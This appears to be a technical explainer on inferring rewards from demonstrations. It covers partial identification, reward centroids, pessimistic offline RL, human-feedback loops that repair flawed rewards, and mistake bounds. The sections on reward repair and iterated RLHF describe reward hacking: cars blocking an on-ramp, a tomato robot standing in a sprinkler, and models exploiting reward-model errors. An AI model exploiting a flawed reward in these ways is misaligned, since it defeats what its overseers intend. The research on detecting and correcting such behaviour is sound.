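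Economists have proved that when data only narrow a quantity down to a range, the prior still shapes the posterior within that range even with unlimited data, as *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) explains. Suppose a policy visits none of the demonstrated states, so its return could be anything from 0 to 10. With a uniform prior, the central 90% of the posterior runs from 0.5 to 9.5 however much data is collected, so it never includes a true return of 9.8. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes a general conflict between such intervals and ordinary confidence intervals, which have to cover the true value at the stated rate wherever it lies.

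Analysts can avoid the problem by placing a prior only on what the data determine and reporting the full range of returns that remain possible. The prior's influence then fades as data accumulate, but in this example they could report only that the return lies between 0 and 10.

Demonstrations can test a prior's predictions about observed choices, but not what it implies about rewards that don't affect those choices.

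### Averaging the rewards that fit

Planning with the average of the fitting rewards avoids relying on an arbitrary one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, take a bounded part of the feasible set and use its centroid, or average reward. They derive a formula for the centroid and an efficient way to estimate it from recorded demonstrations alone. Because returns are linear in the reward, a policy's return under the centroid equals its average return over the rewards in the set:

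$$J_{\bar R}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{R}\left[J_R(\pi)\right]$$

In the earlier example of a person who chose a muffin over cake or soup, a reward that nearly fit led an optimizer to serve soup. The optimizer could instead use the centroid, or average, of all rewards that give each dish a value between 0 and 1 and rank the muffin highest. The centroid gives the muffin 0.75 and the other two dishes 0.375 each, so the optimizer serves the muffin. If a new dish appeared whose reward could be anything from 0 to 1, its average would be 0.5 and the optimizer would still serve the muffin.

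Averaging over a set of rewards doesn't remove errors caused by the choice of set. At the junction, one possible set contains all the rewards between −1 and 1 that make the left turn optimal. By symmetry, its centroid gives positive rewards to turning left and parking at the harbor, and negative rewards of equal size to turning right and parking at the mall. After the roadworks close the road to the harbor, an optimizer with this centroid circles forever, because each left turn earns a positive reward and parking at the mall earns a negative one. A bounded set that allowed rewards only for destinations would have a different centroid, and optimizing that centroid would send the driver to the mall.

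The centroid therefore acts much like a prior. Optimizing it gives the best average result over the chosen set, but doesn't limit regret under any particular reward in the set. Demonstrations also can't show that the true reward is close to the average, because every reward in the set explains them.

### Penalizing what nobody has done

A developer can also lower the inferred reward wherever it is uncertain. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this approach, called pessimism, for systems that learn from a fixed dataset. Pessimistic value iteration, for example, subtracts a penalty $\Gamma$ that grows with the uncertainty about each state and action:

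$$\tilde Q(s,a) = \hat R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\tilde V(s')\right] - \Gamma(s,a)$$

The guarantee is easiest to see for a single choice. Suppose each option's penalty $b_i$ is at least as large as the error in its estimate, and the system chooses the option $i$ with the highest value of $\hat R_i - b_i$. If $j$ is the best option, then

$$R_i \;\ge\; \hat R_i - b_i \;\ge\; \hat R_j - b_j \;\ge\; R_j - 2b_j$$

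The regret is at most $2b_j$, so this bound depends only on the uncertainty about the best option. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) gives the example of a poorly sampled option that looks best by chance. A pessimistic system avoids that option and chooses one whose regret has this kind of bound.

In the earlier example, 100 demonstrated options are worth 1 each and 100 undemonstrated options are worth 0, but the estimates for the undemonstrated options are ten times noisier. A penalty of four standard deviations lowers the highest estimate among the demonstrated options from 1.25 to 0.85 and the highest among the undemonstrated options from 2.5 to −1.5, so the system correctly chooses a demonstrated option. The guarantee limits its regret to 0.8, and the actual regret is 0.

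For inferred rewards, it is hard to know how large the penalty has to be. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes basing the penalty for language models on how unfamiliar a response is. It trains a network to predict a reward model's internal activations on typical responses, and treats a large prediction error as a sign of unfamiliarity. The penalty is then applied when a system picks the best of many responses. This may catch strange responses that exploit the reward model, but the proof above doesn't apply, because a measure of unfamiliarity isn't a bound on the reward's error.

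A stricter approach needs no error estimate. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) shows that a classic form of pessimism amounts to giving the lowest possible reward to every state and action missing from the data. That keeps the optimizer away from the twenty bags and the abandoned quarry. But it can't stop the driver from circling at the junction, because the left turn is the most common action in the data.

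Pessimism makes the system safer, but it also makes the system pass up good options that nobody has tried. If the 100 undemonstrated options were each worth 2 instead of 0, the highest estimate among them would be about 4.5, or 0.5 after the penalty, so the system would still choose a familiar option worth 1.

Pessimism can rule out every option. In an example from *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026), a system scores each response by the lowest reward it gets from any reward function that fits the observed behavior. Both responses in the example score 0, so the system can't identify a good one.

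Whether pessimism is the right choice depends on which options the data cover. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu et al., 2021) compares three ways to choose among options using noisy measurements of their rewards: subtracting a penalty for uncertainty (pessimism), adding a bonus for it (optimism), and ignoring it. The paper proves that all three have nearly the best possible worst-case regret. Pessimism does better when the data cover a good option and no bad ones, because optimism then picks a bad option that nobody tried. If the data cover only bad options, pessimism picks one of those, while optimism finds a good one.

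Xiao and colleagues give another reason to favor pessimism. If chance determines which of $k$ options the data cover well, the regret bound for pessimism is lower than the bound for optimism with probability at least $1 - 1/k$, or 99% for a hundred options. The argument for pessimism is stronger when the demonstrators are competent, because their demonstrations are likely to include good options, but if they perform poorly, pessimism would keep the system at their level.

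How much reward an analyst gives up by being pessimistic also depends on what the analyst assumes about untried options. If the analyst assumes only smoothness, the guaranteed reward of a new option is the reward of some demonstrated option minus $L$ times the distance between them, so it can never exceed the reward of the best demonstrated option. A pessimistic farmer who assumed only smoothness would therefore always spread three bags, avoiding the disaster at twenty but never discovering that five are better.

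## What is gained by collecting evidence where the optimizer goes

The pessimistic farmer could find out whether five bags are better than three by spreading five and looking at the crop. Researchers can test an inferred reward in the same way, by letting the optimizer propose behavior that nobody has demonstrated and asking people to judge it.

### The loop and when to stop it

1. Optimize the current inferred reward.
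2. Show people the resulting behavior, often next to something familiar.
3. Collect their judgments, comparisons or corrections.
4. Refit the reward to all the evidence so far.
5. Repeat.

It is hard to know when to stop collecting evidence. Refitting changes the reward, which usually changes the optimum, and the new optimum may again be something nobody has judged.

How long this goes on depends on how the learner generalizes. Suppose twenty bags are available and people's judgments reveal the exact true reward of any amount they see. The fitted line sends the optimizer to twenty bags, and people judge that amount along with the three familiar ones. Three learners could then behave quite differently:

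- One that fits a parabola to the four values goes straight to five bags, the true optimum.
- One that corrects only the judged amounts, and keeps the line for the rest, tries nineteen bags next, then eighteen, and so on down to four. It settles on five only after trying everything, and ten of its trials have a negative true reward.
- One that draws straight lines between the judged amounts predicts a steady decline from three bags to twenty. It stops at three and never tries five.

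### Why evidence along the optimizer's path can be enough

The best argument for the loop is that the reward doesn't have to be right everywhere. The second term of the regret bound is how much the inferred reward overvalues the places where its own optimum goes. Demonstrations provided little evidence about this term, but judgments of the optimizer's behavior measure it directly. If the loop stops at behavior that people have judged accurately, the term is close to zero, however wrong the reward is elsewhere.

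This evidence does not remove the first term, which is how far the reward undervalues the places where the best policy goes. The learner that stopped at three bags had undervalued five bags by 30, and no judgment of its own choices would have revealed this.

The same algebra works for any policy we compare with the optimum. If we choose the demonstrators' policy $\pi^E$ instead of the best one, we get

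$$J_R(\pi^E) - J_R(\hat\pi) \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi^E}}\left[R - \hat R\right] + \mathbb{E}_{d^{\hat\pi}}\left[\hat R - R\right]\right)$$

Both averages are now over behavior that people can look at. Accurate judgments of these two policies can therefore certify that the optimum is no worse than what the demonstrators did. (People could also compare the two policies directly, without any reward function. The reward is still useful for finding a policy worth comparing.)

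Following the optimizer can also greatly reduce the amount of evidence needed. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* proves this for a simple case with $n$ options, in which the initial reward overrates one bad option and ranks the best option second. One comparison that exposes the overrated option is enough, whereas comparing random pairs takes $n/2$ comparisons on average, or 50 for a hundred options.

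### A limit on the number of serious mistakes

Under strong assumptions, a learner makes only a finite number of mistakes. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) consider a learner that performs a series of tasks for a person. Each task has its own known reward $R_t$, such as a bonus for parking the car. The person also has a fixed, unknown reward $\theta^*$ that applies to every task, such as courtesy to other drivers. The learner proposes a policy for each task. If the policy falls more than $\epsilon$ short of the best possible, it counts as a mistake, and the person demonstrates the best behavior.

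The learner keeps an ellipsoid that contains every reward still possible, and acts as if the one at its center, $c$, were true. Let $x$ be the share of discounted time that its policy spends in each state, and $x^*$ the same for the person's policy. The learner's policy is optimal for $R_t + c$, but under $R_t + \theta^*$ it loses more than $\epsilon$. Subtracting one statement from the other gives

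$$(\theta^* - c)\cdot(x^* - x) > \epsilon$$

So the true reward lies on a known side of a plane through the center. The learner discards the other half and encloses what is left in a new ellipsoid, whose volume is at most $e^{-1/(2(d+1))}$ times the old one, where $d$ is the number of unknown reward values. Rewards very close to the true one survive every cut, so the shrinking has to end. If all the unknown values lie between −1 and 1, the number of mistakes is at most

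$$2d(d+1)\ln\frac{4\sqrt d}{\epsilon}$$

For a world with 11 states, one of which serves as the zero point, $d = 10$. With a tolerance of 0.1 in average reward per step, the bound is about 1,065 mistakes, and with 101 states it rises to about 121,000. Amin and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm makes a number of mistakes at least proportional to $d\log(1/\epsilon)$, so some dependence on $d$ is unavoidable.

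The bound holds for any sequence of tasks, however long, even if an adversary chooses the tasks. But it doesn't limit when the mistakes happen. A driver's assistant could go a thousand days without a mistake because the roads never changed, then circle the junction on the first day of the roadworks. So people can't stop watching just because the mistakes seem to have ended.

The learner could stop collecting evidence if it had identified the reward itself, which is much easier when it can choose the tasks. In one construction, the person can either stay in a state or leave for a reference state, and the learner adds a known reward to each state to find the amount at which the person's choice changes. This is a binary search over all the states at once, so four demonstrations are enough to find every reward to within 0.1. Outside a simulator, though, nobody can set up such tasks for dangerous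 states.

The theorem also assumes that the reward depends only on known states or features, that the learner knows where actions lead in each task, and that the person notices every loss above $\epsilon$ and then acts optimally. Amin and colleagues suggest that a loss the person doesn't notice shouldn't count as a mistake. That is reasonable for a slightly crooked parking job but not for a harm that shows up years later.

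The count also gives a scratched bumper and a fatal crash the same weight. In the main version, the learner only proposes a policy, so a person could catch a mistake before anyone carries out the policy. In a more practical version, the learner acts, and the person takes over from the state where it made the mistake, which a fresh demonstration from the start might never reach. The bound then grows by a factor of roughly $1/\epsilon^2$. Taking over also helps little if the damage is already done.

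### What happened when researchers ran the loop

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* starts from a flawed reward that a person wrote by hand and adds a learned correction $g_t$ after each round:

$$\hat R_{t+1} = \hat R_{\text{initial}} + g_t$$

In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward and compares its runs with those of a reference policy, such as a rough imitation of human driving. A simulated judge labels one run as better, using the logit rule under the true reward.

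| Environment | What the initial reward led to | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Cars block the on-ramp to keep average speed high | 361 |
| Tomatoes | The robot stands in the sprinkler, where everything looks watered | 361 |
| Glucose | The policy saves money at the expense of the patient's health | 1,521 |
| Pandemic | Lockdowns stay strict even when infections are low | 6,241 |

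The fitting procedure is designed to change the initial reward as little as possible. If that reward already ranks two runs correctly, a penalty keeps the correction for both near zero. If it ranks them wrongly, a penalty keeps the correction for the better run near zero, so the learner mainly lowers the reward of the worse one. Without these penalties, the tomato robot learned to overvalue whatever the reference policy did and stopped looking for other tomatoes.

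After two rounds, the repaired rewards produced better policies than any of the alternatives in three environments and matched the best alternative in the fourth, traffic. The final policies beat the reference policy in all four. A randomly initialized reference policy worked about as well, which suggests that the reference policy mainly has to provide a useful contrast. The initial reward mattered more. When it was replaced with a random network in the tomato world, the method didn't reach near-optimal performance.

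One alternative compared only runs from its own policies. The tomato robot passed a few tomatoes on its way to the sprinkler, and the judge preferred runs that watered more of them. The learner therefore raised the reward around those tomatoes, and the robot never explored the rest of the grid. Methods that learned a reward from scratch often improved and then got worse as comparisons accumulated, because a small change in the reward can cause a large change in the optimum. Someone who couldn't see the true reward wouldn't know when to stop.

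With the repair method, a policy that stays the same after a refit is at least as good as the reference. This is because the refitted reward agrees with every comparison, including those between the policy and the reference, and still rates the policy as optimal. The proof assumes that the judge compares every possible pair of runs from the two policies, without noise, based on how far each run falls short of optimal behavior. The policy may still not be the best one. Once it beats the reference, the comparisons may already agree with the reward, and the learner then has no reason to raise the reward of a better option that it undervalues.

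The result also depends on how long the optimizer runs. The glucose policy deteriorated with much longer training, although the traffic and pandemic policies didn't, so the researchers advise training a new policy for about as many steps as during repair. Like another round of the loop, longer training can lead to behavior that no comparison covered, but no one judges that new behavior.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF on a small language model. In each round, the current model answered 1,000 prompts twice, and a much larger reward model, standing in for human judges, chose the better answer. They then trained a new reward model and optimized the language model against it. Over the rounds, the learned rewards came closer to the judge's, and training exploited their errors less. Most versions of the procedure gained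 little after the third round, and every version still showed some exploitation after the fourth.

Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones. Restarting the language model from its original state each round was also robust, but models that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early exploitation. Wolf and colleagues ask whether repeated refitting solves the problem, postpones it, or keeps replacing one exploit with another. Four rounds are too few to settle this, but the shrinking gap is evidence against the most pessimistic answer, at least for an optimizer of fixed strength.

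### Asking where the possible loss is highest

A learner can also ask for help before its policy goes wrong. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) uses the posterior quantile of regret described in the last section, but calculates it separately for each starting state. The learner finds the state where its current policy could lose the most, asks the person what to do there, refits the reward and repeats. It stops when the highest of these quantiles falls below a threshold, such as 5% of the best possible return.

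Suppose someone shows a robot where to put a vase by placing it in the center of a table. The person may want it in the center, near a cup, or anywhere on the table. The robot considers new arrangements of the other objects, picks the one where its best guess could be most wrong, and asks where the vase should go. In simulated tests, this method led to smaller errors than asking about random arrangements, and the 95% quantile stayed above the largest actual error on average.

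Risk-based questioning differs from asking wherever the learner is unsure what the person would do. In one grid world, every path from certain states crossed a blue square, so uncertainty about blue squares didn't affect the best choice there. A method based on uncertainty about actions still asked another question there, while the risk-based learner asked about a yellow square that the robot could avoid. In another grid world, asking at random took 3.45 times as many demonstrations as risk-based questioning to bring the worst-case loss close to zero. The advantage was smaller when most questions were informative.

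The person can also critique the robot's behavior instead of giving a demonstration. The robot shows what it would do from the riskiest state, and the person marks the good and bad parts. This only requires them to recognize good behavior, so they can help with tasks they can't perform themselves.

Brown and colleagues assume that demonstrators follow the logit rule, and their learner only accounts for losses under rewards in its posterior. If every reward in the posterior is a rising line, twenty bags is the best choice under all of them. The learner then calculates a possible loss of zero, so it never queries people about twenty bags. Showing people that optimum anyway would expose the error.

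### Judging behavior before anyone carries it out

Spreading twenty bags to see what happens ruins a field, and some experiments would do far worse. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, therefore ask people about behavior that exists only in a learned model of the environment. Their method invents a trajectory $\tau$ by maximizing

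$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where $p(\tau)$ is how likely the trajectory is under the learned model, and $J$ measures how useful it would be to ask about it. The method uses four versions of $J$. They favor trajectories with a high predicted reward, with a low predicted reward, on which several reward networks disagree, or unlike anything people have already judged.

In one test, an agent had to reach a goal region while avoiding a trap. The demonstrations started in the lower left and moved up and right to the goal, so the first reward network predicted even higher reward further up and right, the same mistake as with the fertilizer line. The first trajectories with high predicted reward went to the far corner. A simulated user labeled them as neutral, and later trajectories clustered inside the goal.

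The final reward correctly classified every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap, even when it started next to it. Agents whose rewards came only from real trajectories failed 75% of the time. But when the new agent started in the same place as the demonstrations, real trajectories worked as well or better. Removing only the high-reward questions also didn't hurt the navigation results, so the experiment is stronger evidence for inventing trajectories in general than for asking about the optimum.

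The weight $\lambda$ controls how realistic the trajectories have to be. In the navigation task, unrealistic trajectories were essential because they reached places the agent couldn't get to from its starting point. In a car-racing game, unrealistic trajectories were hard to interpret, and realistic ones worked best. Reddy and colleagues add that people may be unable to judge the results of running a transit system or planning a long course of drug treatment. They let the user decide when to stop, and the user can look at what receives the highest and lowest rewards.

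Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried this method with human contractors in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. The contractors spent 160 hours exploring a simulated arena with apples and either cliff edges or blocks that the agent must not touch. A neural network learned from their exploration to generate video of what would happen next. People then spent 10 hours watching generated clips and drawing curves to show how good each moment was. The first round used clips of random behavior, and the second used clips that the reward network rated especially high or low.

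The resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average, with 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events in the cliff arena than ordinary reinforcement learning. Most of those events were mistakes by the contractors while exploring. But the agent was a weak optimizer. It compared 128 random plans at a time, so it would rarely find an unlikely exploit.

Even a simple plan could exploit another flaw in this reward. Following their instructions, people drew higher curves the closer the agent came to an apple, so the best policy would have been to stand next to an apple forever. The researchers had to write an extra reward for eating it. In this case, the mistake of treating a means as an end came from the judgments themselves.

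Hypothetical trajectories also move part of the coverage problem from the reward to the model of the environment. A model trained on one, two and three bags might predict a lush field at twenty, and people would approve of it. Rahtz and colleagues found that their agent was about as safe when they removed every fall from the model's training data. But people already know that cliff edges are dangerous, so they could mark the danger before the model showed a fall, which they couldn't do for a danger they had never heard of.

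### When people misjudge the optimum

Let $R_J$ be the reward that people's judgments express. The inferred reward's error at its optimum then has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{d^{\hat\pi}}\left[\hat R - R\right] = \mathbb{E}_{d^{\hat\pi}}\left[\hat R - R_J\right] + \mathbb{E}_{d^{\hat\pi}}\left[R_J - R\right]$$

More rounds reduce the first part but not the second, which they may even increase, because the optimizer searches for behavior that people rate highly, including behavior they overrate. If people watched the tomato robot through its own camera, they would see a garden full of watered tomatoes whenever the robot stood in the sprinkler. The simulated judges in the repair experiments couldn't make this mistake because they had access to the true reward.

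Someone who judges clips of the optimizer's behavior sees what it actually does, which no record of earlier behavior can show. But the judge may be unfamiliar with the outcome and loses nothing by being wrong, whereas people who act of their own accord usually choose among options they know and live with the results.

Interpreting judgments also requires its own model of how people choose. In the three-state world, more snapshots from the optimizer's policy would never reveal that staying in the instrumental state is a mistake, but long enough runs would. This is part of why the repair experiments compared whole runs in most environments.

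Careful trials can avoid some of the danger. If the optimizer is allowed to go only one bag beyond what people have already judged, it tries four bags, then five, then six. The reward falls at six, so a farmer who assumes it has a single peak goes back to five. None of these trials does worse than three bags. But if a ship's captain goes through slightly thicker ice on each trip, nothing looks wrong until the hull fails at 80 centimeters.
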